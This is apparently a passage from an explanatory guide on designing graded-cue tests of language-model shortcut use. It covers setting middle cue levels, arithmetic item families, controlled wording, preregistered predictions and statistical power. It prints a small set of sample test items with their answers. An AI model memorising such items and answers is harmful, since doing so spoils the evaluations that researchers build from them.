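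Li and colleagues describe the shift as roughly constant and support this with correlations of at least 0.80 between the curves. Correlation is a poor test of that claim, because a curve half as steep as another can still correlate perfectly with it. Qwen3-8B's shift was 8.8 at 10 metres but averaged 4.9 over all distances, so its car-wash curve was probably somewhat flatter. The main conclusion still holds, because six of the seven curves crossed from "walk" to "drive" and so can't have been flat.

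Strengthening a cue can also change the right answer. In another sweep, a person needed a tyre repaired, and the name of a nearby business became increasingly car-related, ending with a full-service gas station with a car care centre. Such a place might well repair tyres, so the researchers drew no conclusion from that sweep.

### Setting the middle level

A designer should measure how useful the shortcut is at each level instead of relying on the label "weak". The simplest way is to count the steps the shortcut saves. Another way is to run a program that uses only the shortcut and adjust the weak items until its accuracy is about halfway between its scores on the strong and control versions. SenseMath's program scored at least 70% on the strong version and about 25% on the control, so a reasonable target would be around 48%.

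More than one middle level makes the test much more demanding of rival explanations. This family has two:

| Problem | Left to add after subtracting first | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,413 + 5,362 − 5,358 | 4 | 2,417 |
| 2,413 + 5,362 − 5,328 | 34 | 2,447 |
| 2,413 + 5,362 − 5,128 | 234 | 2,647 |
| 2,413 + 5,362 − 1,128 | 4,234 | 6,647 |

Solving any of the problems from left to right requires the same addition and then a four-digit subtraction with one borrow, in the last column. Subtracting first saves less work in each successive row of the table. Current models would make too few mistakes on numbers this short, but the pattern extends easily to longer ones. A fair graded series is harder to build for multiplication, because long factors just below a power of ten contain repeated 9s.

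The versions of a question written in words should differ only in the cue. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) does this by inserting one sentence before the answer instruction, ranging from a third party's passing guess to a plain opinion. Designers should also inspect the final prompts. In this study, software had made the versions with and without one type of cue identical in 24% of cases, and the researchers had to exclude these from some calculations.

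Before running the models, the designer should write down the expected order and the expected results under each prompt. For the family above, accuracy should fall from the top row of the table to the bottom under the neutral prompt and stay flat under the computation prompt. The designer should also specify how much shortcut use can vary between levels before the prediction no longer applies.

With three equally spaced levels, the standard test for a linear trend gives the strong score a weight of 1, the weak score 0 and the control score −1, so it only compares strong with control. To show that the effect is graded, a researcher has to find higher scores on the strong version than on the weak version, and higher scores on the weak version than on the control.

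Testing for a graded effect takes more data than a single comparison. If the gap between the strong and control versions is 16 points and the weak version falls halfway, each step is 8 points. With 400 families and scores around 65%, the standard error of each step is about 3.4 points if the scores are independent. A test at the usual 5% level would detect a given step about two-thirds of the time, but would detect both steps less than half the time.
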